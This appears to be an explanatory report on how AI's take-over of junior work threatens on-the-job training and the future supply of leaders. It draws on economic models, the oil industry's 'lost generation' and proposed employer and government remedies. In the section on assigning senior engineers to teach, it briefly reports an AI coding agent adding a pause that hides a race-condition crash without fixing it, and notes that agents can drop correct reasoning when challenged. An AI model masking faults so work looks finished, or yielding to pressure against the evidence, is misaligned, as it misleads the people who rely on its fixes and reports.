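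A cut from 100 recruits to 60 is also larger than most of the evidence suggests. The American firms in the Harvard study that adopted AI probably reduced junior hiring by about a quarter, which would leave the accounting firm with 15 people instead of 20. A temporary cut would do less damage. If the firm chooses its leaders from everyone with eight to twelve years' experience, and hires 60 juniors a year for three years and then returns to 100, that pool never shrinks by more than about 28%.

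Few firms make everyone with ten years' experience a leader. If the firm has only five top posts to fill, 12 candidates are enough, though they give it less choice than 20 would. If ability follows a bell curve, the five best of 12 people would on average be about a third of a standard deviation less able than the five best of 20. This probably overstates the loss, because a firm that cuts its intake presumably tries to reject the weakest applicants.

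Unlike the other solutions, recruiting from rivals can't work for every firm. If ten accounting firms each hire 60 juniors instead of 100, a decade later they might need 200 people with ten years' experience and have only 120. Offering higher pay doesn't produce more of them in the short run. The people the firms turned away might help if they had trained elsewhere, for example at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract good graduates.

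### Why a firm may let others do the training

Most of what a junior accountant learns is useful to any accounting firm, so a rival can hire the accountant without having paid for the training. Economists use the term "general training" for training that makes a worker more valuable to many employers.

Suppose that training a junior costs a firm $60,000 more than the junior's work brings in. Over the following years, the trained accountant brings in $100,000 more than their salary for whichever firm employs them. Training is therefore worthwhile for the industry as a whole. But if half the trainees leave for a rival once trained, the firm that trained them gets back an average of only $50,000 per trainee, a loss of $10,000 each. The rival gains $100,000 from each one it hires without paying for the training. Even if both firms know a shortage is coming, each would do better to let the other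 train.

Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, trace this argument to the economist Arthur Pigou, who made it in 1912. Gary Becker was more hopeful in 1964, arguing that the right amount of training would take place as long as workers could afford it. He reasoned that if employers compete freely for trained workers, pay rises until it matches what those workers produce. A firm can then never earn back the cost of general training, so it won't pay for any. But the workers receive the whole benefit, so they have good reason to pay for the training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn.

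Many juniors can't accept lower pay in return for training. A graduate with rent to pay and no savings may have to take a better-paid job with less training, and banks rarely lend against what somebody might earn as a senior accountant. Acemoglu and Pischke add that training is hard to specify in a contract. An employer can promise mentoring in return for a low wage, then use the junior for ordinary work, and a court would find it difficult to decide what the junior was owed.

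They also show that firms often do pay for general training, which Becker's theory rules out. In Germany in 1991, an apprentice cost an employer almost DM 30,000 a year and produced work worth about DM 12,000. The net cost was DM 18,000, or about DM 6,000 excluding part-time trainers, whom the firm would have employed anyway. Yet the apprentices followed a prescribed curriculum, took an outside exam and could then work for anyone in the trade.

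Acemoglu and Pischke argue that firms train workers because training often raises a worker's output by more than it raises their pay. If output rises by $20,000 a year and pay by $12,000, the firm gains $8,000 for every year the worker stays. Pay can rise less than output because changing jobs is difficult and rivals can't easily tell how good another firm's employee is. The profit has to grow with the worker's skill, because a firm that made the same $8,000 on an untrained worker would gain nothing by training anyone.

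Self-interest should therefore lead employers to keep training some people, even if rivals poach them. But AI makes training more expensive by taking over the useful work that juniors do while they learn. If the German apprentices had produced nothing, the full net cost of each would have risen by about two-thirds, from about DM 18,000 to almost DM 30,000. A shortage of experienced people could make firms even more reluctant to train for a time, because rivals would offer more to hire away their trained staff.

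### Models of AI and apprenticeship

Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics calls the loss of useful junior work the "AI-Becker problem". In *The AI Becker problem*, on the blog Silicon Continent, he gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. That revenue covers the associate's salary and makes the training affordable.

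Garicano and Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management turned this idea into a mathematical model of one expert and one apprentice. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for training. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two ways AI affects this exchange. AI raises the skill level an apprentice needs to be useful, because they must be able to do something AI can't. An apprentice who starts at a higher level also finishes sooner, so the expert gets fewer years of cheap work. But AI may also make advanced apprentices more productive and give them more to learn.

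Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* uses an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In their model, if the ratio is greater than e (about 2.718), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if a fully trained lawyer using AI brings in $900,000 a year and the novice brings in $300,000, the ratio is 3. If AI improves so that a novice must bring in $400,000 to outperform it, while the trained lawyer still brings in $900,000, the ratio falls to 2.25. Training may still pay at that ratio, but that is no longer certain in the model.

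The result implies that training can become unprofitable even if the apprentice never leaves for a rival. It also implies that AI could damage training in one profession and improve it in another, depending on how much AI helps the experts in each.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automation changes whom juniors learn from. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and a novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each project needs one expert and five novices. The best 20 experts then train everybody. If AI takes over a fifth of the novices' work, each project needs only four novices, so the best 20 experts train 80 people and the next five train the other 20. Every novice still has a job, and total output rises at once because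 more experts are running projects. But a fifth of the next generation has learned from less skilled experts, and expertise grows more slowly from then on.

The novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money, and AI has reduced the value of their work, which is all they can offer. Ide finds that the harm can outweigh the immediate gain. The result can reverse if AI saves the best experts enough time to run more projects, since they could then take on more novices in total.

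The model produces no unemployment partly because every novice in it works whatever the wage. That result is still a reason to be careful with the job counts in the American and European studies. If graduates who would have joined leading law firms now start at mid-sized ones, as some anecdotal reports suggest, a count of junior lawyers would miss the change. Direct evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors is scarce, but there is better evidence that mentors matter. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which young engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

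*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) explains why individual juniors may not be able to solve the problem by offering to work for less. In the paper's model, workers learn from the tasks they perform and later become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. Skills are useful throughout an industry, and each firm is too small to affect how much the industry's workers learn. One junior's pay cut isn't enough to change a firm's decision to automate.

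If people learn a lot from their work, such an economy can settle into one of two states. In the first, firms leave many tasks to juniors, who become skilled managers and create more tasks for the next juniors to learn from. In the second, firms automate most junior work, few people become skilled managers, and the economy creates fewer new tasks. Cheaper AI improves the first state and worsens the second. In the extreme case, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", AI does all the entry-level work and learning on the job stops. Workers bear nearly all the loss from being in the second state. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so employers would have little financial reason to leave it.

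In the model, cheap AI can be good or bad for the supply of future leaders, depending on how much junior work employers keep. If people learn little from their work, the economy has only one possible end state. Where there is more than one, the model does not determine which a real economy would reach.

### Freezes followed by hiring booms

The model closest to the accounting firm's arithmetic comes from Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*. To keep the number of seniors steady, a firm has to replace those who leave with juniors who have learned enough. The number of juniors it needs for each senior is

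s / (q × (1 − j)),

where s is the share of seniors who leave in each period, j is the share of juniors who leave, and q is the chance that a junior learns enough to become a senior. If 10% of seniors and 15% of juniors leave each year, and a junior has a 10% chance of qualifying, the firm needs about 1.2 juniors per senior. If AI doubled the speed of learning, it would need only 0.6, and the "career diamond" that Seramount predicts would be a healthy shape. If AI halved the speed of learning, the firm would need 2.4 juniors per senior, and cutting junior jobs would be exactly the wrong response.

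The formula doesn't include workers' productivity, so if AI makes people more productive without changing how fast they learn, the firm eventually employs fewer juniors and seniors, in the same ratio as before. The number of juniors can swing widely in the meantime, though. In one example that Friebel and colleagues simulate, AI raises each senior's output by about 70% and hardly helps juniors. The firm's existing seniors can then do almost all the work. The model's equations imply that the number of juniors falls from 43 to about one, jumps to 40 in the next period, drops to 26 and finally settles near 30.

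The number of seniors falls from 41 to 24 after the freeze, about 15% below the firm's eventual level of 29. Juniors do the work in the meantime, so it all gets done, but the firm depends heavily on inexperienced people. The juniors who entered the job market during the freeze become a "lost cohort", while those who come after them benefit from the shortage. Each period in this example must represent several years, because 41% of seniors leave in each one.

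The managers in the model know all this in advance and still freeze hiring. In the model's basic version, they can recruit seniors from outside who are as good as their own, so no firm has a reason to hire juniors now in order to have seniors later. When Friebel and colleagues assume instead that people promoted from within are more productive, a freeze also reduces the firm's future value. That is closer to the case IBM's chief HR officer made for hiring juniors.

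### Petroleum engineers after the 1980s

The oil industry has been through something similar without AI. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, companies cut recruitment and shed staff. Some people warned almost immediately that the industry would be short of skilled staff when business recovered, according to World Oil's *Career Connections*. Few companies acted on the warning. The Society of Petroleum Engineers, or SPE, describes a stagnant decade in which the industry hired few petroleum engineers, and hiring picked up only after 2000, when prices rose. Many students who had enrolled during the boom graduated into unemployment and became a "lost generation", as JPT's *Deja Vu* puts it. (JPT is the society's magazine.)

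By the late 1990s, much of the oil industry's professional workforce was between 40 and 50, with too few younger people to replace them. The industry called the coming wave of retirements the "big crew change". In 2006, the largest age group among the Society of Petroleum Engineers' professional members was 45 to 49. Rigzone's *Lost Generation Of Oil Workers Leaves Few Options For Next Boom* later described a shortage of people from their late 30s to their 50s, just as companies needed to replace retiring senior managers. Pessimists expect AI to cause a similar shortage of successors in offices.

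Companies used most of the solutions open to the accounting firm. They trained younger employees faster, recruited from other industries, persuaded older staff to stay and hired consultants. Promoting younger employees was harder. Partha Ghosh, a senior adviser to Schlumberger Business Consulting, wrote for SPE that most oil and gas companies were still reluctant to give younger people responsibilities that earlier generations had taken on when they were older. He considered the need for new leaders greater than at any time that century and urged companies to take more risks with young people.

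The effect on pay is hard to separate from that of rising oil prices, which would have increased demand for engineers anyway. Hart Energy's *Industry Faces Key Worker Shortage* reported on a survey in which companies named petroleum engineering most often as a field likely to face a shortage, and expected to pay a premium for engineers. It also warned that fear of a shortage might itself cause one, by leading companies to start extra hiring and retention schemes. If companies compete early for the same few experienced people, pay can rise before anyone retires.

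There is little sign that the missing generation held back production. Drilling surged during the years when the industry was short of mid-career engineers. OE Digital's *Have we got talent?* said that the shortage forecast by several studies in 2007 seemed to have "evaporated", at least from the speeches of top managers.

The crew change ended during another slump. Oil prices fell steeply from late 2014, and older professionals left in large numbers over the next two years, according to JPT's *After Years, 'Big Crew Change' Has Passed, But Learning, Training Challenges Remain*. By 2016, the largest age group among SPE's members was 30 to 34. Companies were cutting jobs at the time, so they never had to replace all those people at once. Many of the older engineers also stayed in the industry as consultants or in new jobs.

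Ford Brett, chief executive of the training company PetroSkills, told the magazine that a company needs three to eight years to turn a recruit into a petroleum professional. He didn't think the industry was at risk from its young staff, and saw plenty of opportunity for 40-year-olds "because the line is short now". The industry also repeated its earlier mistake in a milder form. Universities had responded to its appeals by sharply increasing enrolment, and oil prices collapsed just as the new engineers were arriving. This resembles the swings in Friebel and colleagues' model, although oil prices caused much of the movement.

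The oil case supports the claim that an industry can foresee a shortage and still fail to prevent it. It gives less support to predictions of a leadership crisis, because companies adapted, at some cost and with less experienced managers than they would have liked. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because oil companies stopped hiring when they had too little business and needed experienced engineers as much as ever once prices recovered. If an accounting firm stops hiring juniors because AI does their work, AI may later be able to do some of the senior work as well.

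### Whether companies will still need experienced people

A firm with 40% fewer juniors needs fewer managers to supervise them. It still needs people to win clients, settle disputes and take responsibility for the accounts. How many of them it will need depends on what AI can do in the mid-2030s, when this year's recruits would be ready to lead.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and would then speed up its own development. If Patel is right, a shortage of accountants with ten years' experience in 2036 would hardly affect the work itself. Companies might still want people to be legally responsible for decisions, but would need far fewer of them.

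The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an explosive acceleration in AI development would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come after that year as before it. A graduate hired in 2026 would have 14 years' experience by then. If a company planned around Patel's forecast and Erdil's proved right, it would be short of leaders for at least several years.

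Current AI systems are some way from doing all of a senior person's job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, and said that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how fast this is changing. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. In results that Anthropic released in November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

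Clients paid professionals to do these projects, which are above entry level, so the rise suggests that AI is moving into experienced people's work as well as juniors' work. That weakens the assumption that companies will need as many experienced people as before. But even the best system fell short on more than half of the projects, and a freelance project, which has a brief and a final product, is easier to define than a manager's job. A head of department often has to decide what the problem is, persuade people who disagree and deal with the results for years.

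Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects the economy. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, AI helps much less with decisions under real uncertainty, such as how to argue a case unlike any the courts have seen, and whether it helps at all depends largely on the user's own expertise. If this remains true, companies may need fewer experienced people, but the ones they keep will need to be good.

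Nobody can settle this in time for next year's graduate intake, so employers have to decide how much to spend to guard against a possible shortage of leaders. At the net cost of $60,000 in the earlier example, the accounting firm would pay $2.4 million a year to train the extra 40 juniors. Ten years later it would have eight more experienced people, at $300,000 each. The firm would recover some of that through the work of those who stayed for a few years. If AI has taken over most senior work by then, the firm will have wasted part of the money. Otherwise, a firm that trained too few people will need years to catch up or will have to outbid its rivals for experienced staff.

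### Early signs of a shortage

Promotion rates, mid-career pay and the time it takes to fill senior posts should show whether a shortage is developing. Pay is probably the most informative. If experienced people are becoming scarce, their salaries should rise faster than those of other staff. GMAC's salary estimates for business recruits do not show this yet.

A shortage of leaders should also make senior posts take longer to fill, but so can an employer that asks for unusual AI skills or offers too little money. Longer vacancies would be more convincing evidence of a shortage if employers were raising their offers and asking for less experience at the same time.

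Promotions are the hardest to interpret. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) cites the small rise in promotions that the Harvard study found at firms that adopted AI. Faster promotion could mean that AI helps people learn sooner, or that the firm has run out of better candidates. Employers could tell which by recording how much experience people have when they become managers, and how many of those managers fail or lose their staff within two years.

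A shortage caused by missing juniors should also move through the age groups, as the oil industry's did. A fall in hiring that began in 2023 would first make people with two or three years' experience scarce. If the fall continued, the shortage would reach those with five years' experience in 2028 and those with ten in 2033. A general boom would instead raise pay at every level.

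## What employers and governments propose for training junior staff

An employer that waits for mid-career salaries to rise before hiring more juniors will be years late, so consultancies, business schools and engineers have already published remedies. Some would keep junior posts open, and others would restore practice to the posts that remain. Governments can also help pay for training that no single firm wants to fund.

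A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. A subsidy can create a junior job in which AI does all the work that a junior would learn from, and even a good mentoring scheme doesn't help a graduate who can't get hired. Many of the proposals also come from organisations that sell what they recommend.

### The World Economic Forum's framework

The broadest proposal is the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026), which the Forum developed with PwC and published on 22 June. It has four dimensions, which Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert (2026), in *A framework for safeguarding and reinventing early career pathways*, describe roughly as follows:

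- job access, or how organisations can keep meaningful ways into work open
- job design, or how roles should change as AI takes over tasks
- talent pipelines, or how organisations can go on producing managers, specialists and leaders
- education and skill alignment, or how schools and universities can keep pace with what employers need.

The four headings work well as a checklist because an employer can do well on one and badly on another. An accounting firm that still hires 100 graduates a year but has AI write all their reports has a problem with job design but not with access. The firm can't use the headings to work out how many graduates it needs or how many reports those graduates should write themselves. Beatove Moreale and Leliaert (2026), in *AI is transforming entry-level work*, concede that there is "no established playbook" for redesigning work.

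The staffing company Randstad has introduced a compulsory AI course for all employees and is defining the skills each job requires. The course is probably worthwhile, but a junior who uses AI tools well may still lack the experience to notice when the output is wrong.

Humphries and colleagues also report that 45% of entry-level workers spend more time working because of AI. Employers should consider this before adding training to a junior's week without removing other work. Humphries and both colleagues work for PwC, which advises companies on their workforces and promotes that service alongside the framework.

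### Keeping junior posts open

In October 2026 CEMS, an international alliance of business schools, gave employers simpler advice. Rotterdam School of Management's *New report* (2026) announced the alliance's study under the headline "Don't replace entry-level jobs with AI tools". One contributor, Nell (2026), writes in *The job market changes but does not disappear* that he feared for about a year that AI would destroy many of the roles CEMS graduates start in, but no longer does. Nell is a professor at WU Vienna and co-founded a company that builds AI agents for small businesses.

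The schools have an interest in junior jobs because they train the people who apply for them. Their advice may be right for employers as a group, but a firm that expects rivals to poach its trainees needs a better reason to follow it. IBM's HR chief gave one, saying that recruiting managers from competitors costs more.

Several proposals concern whom employers hire. McKinsey's advice covers whom to hire, what work to give them and how to apprentice them. On hiring, it recommends looking for people who learn quickly, adapt, and use judgement when the answer is unclear. D2L suggests that applicants submit portfolios of their work, so that recruiters can see how they interpret AI output. Both ideas could help a capable graduate who has never had an office job. But better selection changes who gets a firm's junior posts without increasing the number of posts.

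Beginners could also get work experience before they graduate. D2L wants employers and universities to design degrees together and include periods of paid work, making the degree something like a multi-year internship. This would suit employers like those in Strada's survey, who preferred candidates with experience in a similar role. The World Economic Forum's *Talent readiness for the next generation* describes a related project, the First Mile Sandbox, which connects universities with employers.

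The University of Waterloo (2025) calls for many more such placements in Canada, where it says their growth has stalled. It also reports that just over half of young workers had access to training, and that many of those spent under ten hours a year on it. But placements need willing employers, and a company with no simple work for graduates may have none for students either.

### What a junior would do during the week

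The most practical suggestions come from Hannah Calhoon, vice-president for AI at the job site Indeed and one of the executives quoted in Humphries's *AI and entry-level jobs*. She says juniors should research or draft something by hand before they use AI to improve it, and spend much of their time checking and correcting what AI produces. They should also solve problems with a senior colleague while both use AI, and discuss the strategy as well as the result.

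The junior analyst with a monthly sales report might start the week by writing a first draft without AI. On Tuesday the analyst would get a version from AI and investigate every difference between the two. On Wednesday the analyst would check an AI-written report on a different region, and on Thursday decide with a manager what to do about the region with the odd figures. The manager could ask for the analyst's view before giving their own, because otherwise the analyst may just agree.

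The first rule has the best support, from Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, and following it need not take much time. If a report takes six hours by hand and one hour with AI, writing one a month by hand adds five hours, or about 3% of a 160-hour working month. An employer could require this for only the first six reports, since later ones probably teach less.

Checking is a harder exercise to design well. A beginner who reads a fluent, mostly correct report may approve it without learning anything, and nobody will find out until a mistake causes trouble. A supervisor could put three known errors into a report and count how many the junior finds, to judge whether the junior is ready to check real work. In her World Economic Forum article, Carina Cortez similarly proposes using the tasks that AI has taken over as practice in reviewing its work and deciding what to pass to a senior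 colleague.

McKinsey's second lever includes "two-in-a-box" working, in which a junior and a senior share responsibility for a real problem. The junior helps to frame the question, checks the output and interprets it. McKinsey also recommends rotations through different parts of the business, and its third lever makes mentoring a formal part of the senior person's job. McKinsey gives no results from companies that have tried this, and the article promotes its own consulting practice. Its proposals are still much more specific than Talogy's RISE, which lists skills to protect but doesn't specify what a junior should do day to day.

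Takuya Kodama of the advertising group dentsu told Humphries that some new recruits on its creative teams now work directly alongside senior leaders and use AI to build broad skills early. Kodama added, "We are still learning what works," which is true of the field as a whole.

### Apprenticeships, rotations and simulations

D2L would go further and replace some entry-level roles with internal apprenticeships. Apprentices would move between departments, solve complex problems under a senior mentor, and then move directly into a job that would normally go to an experienced person. For example, an apprentice might spend four months each in finance, sales and operations. During a week in finance, they could prepare part of the budget, defend it to the mentor and sit in on the meeting where managers decide what to cut.

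Rotation shows people how the business fits together, which a future manager needs to know. But four months is often too short to see how a decision turned out. An apprentice who recommends a new price in March and leaves for another department in April may never hear that customers hated it. Employers could fix this at little expense by bringing apprentices back six months later to review their old decisions.

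D2L also recommends AI simulations in which recruits practise managing clients and making decisions. A junior could repeat the same conversation with an angry client five times in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a real client. The experiment in which AI coached people in empathetic communication gives some reason to think such practice can work. D2L's suggestion that simulations could produce the "years of experience" that automation has removed goes well beyond that evidence. In a simulation, the junior doesn't have to keep working with the client afterwards. D2L sells the "modern learning platforms" through which it says companies would deliver these simulations.

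### Assigning senior engineers to teach

The most detailed scheme is for software. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* proposes that companies assign trained senior engineers, or "preceptors", to teach beginners within real product teams. The paper is by Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, and Scott Hanselman, who leads its work with software developers. LeadDev notes that the idea comes from nursing, where an experienced nurse supervises a new one on the ward.

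Russinovich and Hanselman argue that AI makes senior engineers much faster but slows down beginners, who can't yet direct it or judge its work. In one of their examples, a program crashed because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The AI agent added a short pause, which might stop the crashes in testing without fixing the fault, and a beginner could easily think the problem was solved. When the engineer objected, the agent admitted its reasoning was wrong. That isn't much protection for a beginner, because agents can also abandon correct reasoning when challenged.

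Each preceptor would teach three to five juniors for at least a year. Juniors would join in when the preceptor instructs the agent, looks for faults and reviews code, and would ask why an answer fails. When juniors work alone, their coding assistant would ask them questions before writing code, explain what it has written, quiz them, and track what they find difficult. Preceptors could use records of these conversations to plan the next lesson.

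For the race condition, the assistant might first ask the junior which two processes use the same data. The junior would guess, test the guess and perhaps get it wrong. At their next meeting, the preceptor would see where the reasoning failed and explain how to make the crash happen reliably, so that the junior can tell whether a change fixes the bug or only hides it.

Russinovich and Hanselman accept that beginners will at first reduce a team's output. If a preceptor spends two hours a week with each of four juniors, teaching takes a fifth of a 40-hour week. For a senior engineer who costs the company $200,000 a year, that time would cost $40,000 a year, or $10,000 per junior. The juniors' salaries, minus the value of their work, would add to that cost.

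The scheme may also support fewer juniors than the old system. According to Russinovich and Hanselman, software companies commonly had about ten beginners for each technical lead. A preceptor could teach only three to five. Companies could train more preceptors, but not every good engineer can teach, and those who can are often the ones AI has made most productive.

InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. The article contains no trial of the scheme, and its ratio of juniors to preceptors is an estimate. Microsoft sells coding assistants, so it would benefit from a plan that gives every learner one, with an "effectively unlimited" budget for running it. However, the plan's largest cost is senior people's time, which Microsoft does not sell.

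The experiments with students support giving hints before answers, as long as the assistant explains directly when a junior is stuck. Russinovich and Hanselman cite Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, as a model. But *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of Khan Academy in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found that the gains with an AI tutor were small and similar to those without one, partly because students seldom used the tutor. An engineer with a deadline may well turn off an assistant's guiding questions too.

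Reading the juniors' conversations could also lead them to hide what they don't know, because Russinovich and Hanselman want preceptors to assess juniors as well as teach them. A junior who knows that an assessor will read every question may stop asking basic ones, or ask them on a personal phone. Companies could reduce this problem by not using the records in decisions about pay and promotion.

A company could test the scheme in about a year by randomly assigning juniors to a preceptor or to ordinary supervision, then asking both groups to fix faulty code without AI.

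### Sharing the cost between firms

Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, thinks companies never hired juniors mainly for their output. In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026) argues that partners had to check and often redo a first-year associate's documents. Firms accepted this because it turned beginners into partners, he writes, but many employers have now stopped paying for this training. Harker probably undervalues junior work, which used to cover a good part of the cost of training.

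A levy is the most direct response to firms that poach trained staff from rivals instead of training their own. Since 2017, UK employers with annual pay bills above £3 million have paid 0.5% of that bill, minus a £15,000 allowance, to fund apprenticeships. A firm with a pay bill of £10 million pays £35,000 a year whether or not it trains anyone. It can get the money back by training apprentices, but the levy covers only teaching and assessment, not apprentices' wages or the time of the colleagues who supervise them.

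Employers could also spend levy money on existing staff. A 40-year-old manager studying for a master's-level qualification could count as an apprentice. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cites a finding by the professional body CIPD that British apprenticeships have shifted towards older workers, existing employees and higher qualifications. A levy can therefore increase training without creating any openings for beginners.

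To direct the money to younger people, the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for anyone over 21 from January 2026. That should free money for beginners, but it also ends funding for some routes into accountancy and law that graduates in their early twenties could have used.

### Government measures in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly responded to youth unemployment in general rather than to AI.

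| Country | Measure | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Payments to employers of "foundation" apprentices, mostly aged 16 to 21 | Up to £2,000 per apprentice | From August 2025 |
| UK | Youth Guarantee, including six-month paid jobs for 18- to 21-year-olds after 18 months on benefits and looking for work | £820 million over three years | In the November 2025 budget |
| US | Grants to states to expand registered apprenticeships | Nearly $84 million | Awarded in June 2025 |
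| US | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a duty to report AI-related job cuts | No payment to employers | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 |
| Canada | Wage subsidies for student work placements | C$635.2 million over three years | In the November 2025 budget, for 2026–27 onwards |
| Sweden | Lower payroll tax on employees aged 19 to 23 | Rate cut from 31.42% to 20.81% on monthly pay up to SEK 25,000 | April 2026 to September 2027 |

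The British job guarantee may help the people it covers a great deal, but a graduate who failed to get into an accounting firm last summer would have to spend 18 months on benefits to qualify. In the US, President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to plan for more than a million new active apprentices a year, emphasizing skilled trades. More apprentices in the trades would be welcome, but their training will not prepare them to manage accounting firms. Canada's placements are the most relevant to the entry-level jobs in dispute, because students in business and computing can use them.

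Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the US reporting bill. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill because of AI. The second number matters more for beginners, since most of the decline in junior employment comes from reduced hiring. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

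Reporting would not create jobs, and employers may not know or admit why they left a post empty. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation contributed. According to early press reports, none had ticked the box. A yearly count of recruits by age and previous experience would be easier for companies to provide and for officials to check. Economists could use these counts to look for the effect of AI.

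### Whether apprenticeships and hiring subsidies work

The main risk with any hiring subsidy is that the government pays for people whom firms would have hired anyway, which economists call deadweight. If the subsidy is S per recruit and a share a of the recruits are additional, each extra job costs

S / a.

A payment of £2,000 costs £10,000 per extra job if one recruit in five is additional, and £20,000 if it is one in ten.

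Sweden's 2007 payroll tax cut for young workers shows how expensive it can be to subsidise existing jobs. Egebark and Kaunitz (2013), in *Do Payroll Tax Cuts Raise Youth Employment?*, found only a small effect on employment. Because the cut also covered young people who already had jobs, each new job cost more than four times as much as hiring somebody directly at the average wage. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) later found that the policy had raised youth employment by two to three percentage points, and that firms with many young workers expanded. The tax cut therefore probably created jobs, but at a high cost. Sweden's 2026 version also covers existing employees, although the limit on monthly pay contains the cost.

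A French subsidy during the 2008–09 recession did better. It covered low-paid recruits at firms with fewer than ten employees, and Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019) found in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* that it clearly increased employment. They attribute much of the success to the subsidy being temporary, unexpected and aimed at jobs where wages could not easily rise in response. They estimate that a permanent subsidy in jobs with flexible wages would have cost much more per job. Graduate jobs in accounting or software have more flexible wages, which makes them less promising targets for a subsidy. If AI keeps reducing the value of junior work, a temporary subsidy will also end too soon.

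Governments can spend less on hires that firms would have made anyway by paying only for recruits above a firm's usual number. Suppose a firm normally hires 100 juniors and a subsidy of $5,000 per recruit leads it to hire 105. If the government pays for all of them, it spends $525,000 to get five extra jobs, or $105,000 each. If it pays only for those above 100, it spends $25,000. But the second design still rewards firms that were growing anyway, and it gives nothing to a firm that keeps its intake at 100 when it would otherwise have cut it to 60. Excluding such firms is a serious weakness because the problem consists largely of cancelled junior posts.

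The best British precedent for guaranteed jobs is the Future Jobs Fund, which paid for six-month jobs for unemployed young people from 2009. The government's 2012 evaluation estimated that two years after they started, participants were about 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job than similar people who had not taken part. That is encouraging for the Youth Guarantee, though it doesn't show that subsidised jobs produce managers.

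Apprenticeships seem more likely to do that, because they pay for a period of training and not only for a job. In a 2022 evaluation of a US federal programme, researchers surveyed 68 employers and found that the median employer gained about $144 for every $100 it invested in an apprentice. But the figure includes employers' own estimates of less tangible benefits, such as loyalty, and companies that expected to lose money would probably not have joined. It also predates AI agents that can do much of an office apprentice's work.

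A government that wants future managers as well as jobs could attach conditions to its hiring subsidies. It might pay part of the subsidy when a firm hires a junior, and the rest after a year if the junior has had a named mentor and passes a practical test without AI. An outside body would have to run the test, because a firm that marks its own juniors has an incentive to pass them. Small firms would need help with the paperwork, and some large firms would train juniors for the test. Even so, officials would have a measure of what juniors had learned, as well as the number of jobs subsidised.
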